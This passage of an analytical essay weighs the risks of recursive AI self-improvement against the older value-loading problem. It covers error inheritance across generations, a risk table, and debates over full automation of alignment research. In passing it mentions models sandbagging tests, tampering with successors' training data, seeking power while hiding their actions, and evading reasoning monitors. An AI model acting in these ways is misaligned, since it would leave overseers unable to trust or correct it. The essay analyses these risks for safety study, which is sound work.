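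It is also hard to check whether a model really holds the values it displays. Monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, and Pachocki gives a cause unrelated to their growing skill. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to keep the private reasoning separate.

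Values that a company has checked may not carry over to the next generation of AI. In Omohundro's older theory, a self-improving machine preserves its goals through every rewrite, so the danger is that bad goals last forever. In today's self-improvement loop, each successor is largely a new product of training, so good values can also be lost.

In the equation for inherited error, a machine that preserves its goals perfectly passes on all of its error (*a* = 1) and adds none (*b* = 0). An initial error of 10 is still 10 after twenty generations, so only the starting point matters. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1, the total after twenty generations is about 5. Only about 0.1 of that comes from the initial error, and later generations added the rest. The starting point matters more again if errors grow as they are passed on. When *a* is 1.1 and *b* is still 1, an initial error of 10 becomes 67 after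 twenty generations, and later errors add another 57.

A model could still deliberately try to pass on its goals, for example by tampering with its successor's training data, but it would first have to know what those goals are. Bostrom suggests that people let their final goals drift partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are, and a language model may be in a similar position. If so, a misaligned model that wanted to control its successor's values would also have to solve an alignment problem.

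Law professor Jonathan Zittrain, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, says people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of a "better" AI before it builds the next one. After a few generations, the systems could drift far from the first, even if no single step looked like a mistake.

### The risks side by side

The table compares value loading with the six risk channels. "Good initial values" means that the first model in the loop is well aligned.

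| Risk | What fails | When | Would good initial values prevent it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value loading | People give a very powerful AI the wrong goals | Once, before takeoff | Yes, if the AI preserves them | Possibly nothing until it is too late |
| Human review falls behind | People can't check everything that AI produces | Every day, as output grows | Partly, because honest mistakes remain | Random checks of work that had little review |
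| Human feedback weakens | Training rewards answers that only look good | In every training run | No, because training can change values | Comparing what judges approve with what later proves correct |
| Less time for testing | Testers miss dangerous abilities or habits | Before each new model goes into use | Partly, because testers still have to confirm them | Problems that appear only after release |
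| Errors pass between generations | Flaws travel through data, grading, code and research choices | Each time a model helps to build the next | Only for a while | Comparison with an older model that people trust |
| Safety research lags | Capability research speeds up more | Gradually, over many models | Partly, because good safety judgements remain hard to check | Trials that measure the speed-up in both fields |
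| Gaps widen | Rivals, governments and the public fall behind the leader | Throughout, and most when progress accelerates | Mostly no | Reports on internal models and the pace of progress |

The most important difference, shown in the last column, is whether people get a useful warning. If the older argument is right, they may get none. The six channels leave evidence while there is still time to act, though somebody has to collect it. They also arise repeatedly, so a company that handles one model badly may be able to do better with the next.

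### If the first model were well aligned

We can test whether the channels are separate problems from value loading by supposing that value loading has succeeded. The company's current model would then be honest, care about people and want them to stay in control. It would be no more capable than before, so it would still make mistakes.

The gaps between developers would remain almost unchanged. One company's good model would not improve its rivals' models, and governments would have no more time to respond. The danger of concentrated power depends on which kind of alignment the company achieved. A model with only goal alignment, in Pachocki's sense, might help its owner seize power, while one with value alignment might refuse, though its owner could then train it to be more obedient.

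Errors would also keep passing between generations. The earlier figures for inherited error already assumed a flawless first model, and the total still rose towards 5 or 20, depending on how much error people removed. Weak human feedback could do the same damage, since it acts on the model in training and can overwrite the values it started with. An aligned model would help find these errors and would not try to hide them, so both problems should grow more slowly.

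Human review would become easier because nobody would need to look for sabotage. An honest model could also point reviewers to the changes it was least sure about. In the queue example, though, more than twice as many faults got through after output doubled, even when reviewers checked the riskiest changes first.

Good values would help most with testing and safety research. An aligned model would not deliberately fail tests, and researchers could trust its reports more. But the company would have to find out whether the model was aligned with the same tests and the same shortage of time, and a misaligned model could give similar answers. Outsiders could also misuse an aligned model's abilities if they got around its safeguards.

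These channels would therefore still pose risks if a model started with good values, though some would be weaker. Good initial values would remove the most frightening version of several channels, in which a model actively works against its overseers, but they would not prevent ordinary mistakes, misuse, drift or a race.

### Full automation as a last handover

The strongest reply is that the older problem returns once a company automates everything. Many researchers hope AI will take over alignment research when people can no longer keep up with it. Conitzer thinks fully automating this work "seems a contradiction in terms". If people build an AI to do all later alignment research and then step back, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. Every later system then depends on whether that AI is aligned with humanity.

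This brings back the problem of having a single chance to get the values right, with no later correction. It doesn't require a machine with an explicit utility function or a takeoff that lasts only days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits it has not found a safe way to reach full self-improvement with aligned systems. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But researchers still delegated very little high-level planning, so no handover had taken place.

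The last handover may be easier than value loading, because the AI would not need to get every human value right from the start. It would need to be honest, good at alignment research and willing to ask for help, which is close to Good's "docile enough" condition. In 1982 Good went further and suggested that, because philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. The handover may also be easier because companies would have had years of experience with earlier models, unlike Bostrom's designers in a fast takeoff.

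People could also keep a role in the process after the handover, but Conitzer doubts that it would mean much. If experienced judges rarely overrule a simple program that labels a defendant "high-risk", he argues, people are unlikely to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one. Even a well-meaning AI might not get useful answers from people about choices they can't understand. He compares people in this position to a family dog, which can have a say about dinner or a walk but not about whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

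Conitzer allows one possible exception. An automated alignment researcher could consult faithful simulations of people, which would amount to asking people. Such simulations don't exist, and an imperfect one would depend on the AI's learned model of people, which is the kind of thing alignment has to get right.

Zittrain thinks there may be ways to reverse the handover, but that people might refuse to use them once they depend on the benefits of cheap superintelligence. The old argument requires a machine that resists correction, but in Zittrain's version people could lose their chance to correct the machine even if it doesn't resist.

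The six channels affect how risky a handover would be. A company that has kept careful records, understood its models and preserved a trustworthy older one would know far more about the system it was putting in charge than a company that had fallen behind on all of these. Reducing the everyday risks now therefore also helps prepare for the older problem.

Some critics doubt that a fully automated loop would work at all. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it to microphone feedback that breaks down into noise. It argues that copies of one model tend to repeat themselves instead of finding new ideas, because they have the same training. If this is right, full automation would probably end in stagnation, and the older problem of value loading would become less urgent. Overloaded review and short testing periods would still be problems, because they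 begin long before full automation.

### One problem or several

Another objection is that the channels are all parts of a single alignment problem, which speed only makes worse. Christiano comes close to this view. He argues that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. An intelligence explosion would make that problem harder to solve and failure more harmful. If companies could align every new model and prove that they had succeeded, he would presumably worry much less about how quickly the models arrived.

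This argument is strong for the worst outcomes, because most paths to a permanent loss of control end with a powerful model whose aims people did not intend. It is less useful for deciding what companies should do this year, because nobody knows when a general solution will arrive. Extra reviewers, longer tests and protected human data each reduce part of the danger without one. A general solution would also not prevent some harms, such as criminals attacking hospitals with an AI that does exactly what they ask.

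Pachocki combines the two views. He calls alignment the core problem of AI research, but he doesn't expect better alignment methods alone to be enough. He warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough. He also believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants companies to direct automated research towards alignment, keep people in the loop and slow down where necessary.

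Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world needs them for defence against other AI systems. Kahn calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. Good's 1965 paper contained a similar tension, because he wanted the machine early and also under control. The defensive argument is reasonable for specific jobs, such as fixing security flaws before attackers find them, but much weaker as a general reason for speed, because each stronger model could justify the next. Pachocki also warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

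Conitzer argues that both sides lack clear frameworks for thinking about what recursive self-improvement would lead to. He isn't sure that anyone has thought hard about whether a real takeoff would produce a stronger version of today's AI or something no human can understand.

The comparison with value loading depends on what kind of AI results from self-improvement. With a stronger version of today's AI, people could collect the evidence in the table's last column and act on it. With an AI that no human could follow, they could not interpret that evidence, and the outcome would depend on the values of the last system they understood. Conitzer wants more clarity about these possibilities before anyone starts the self-improvement process.
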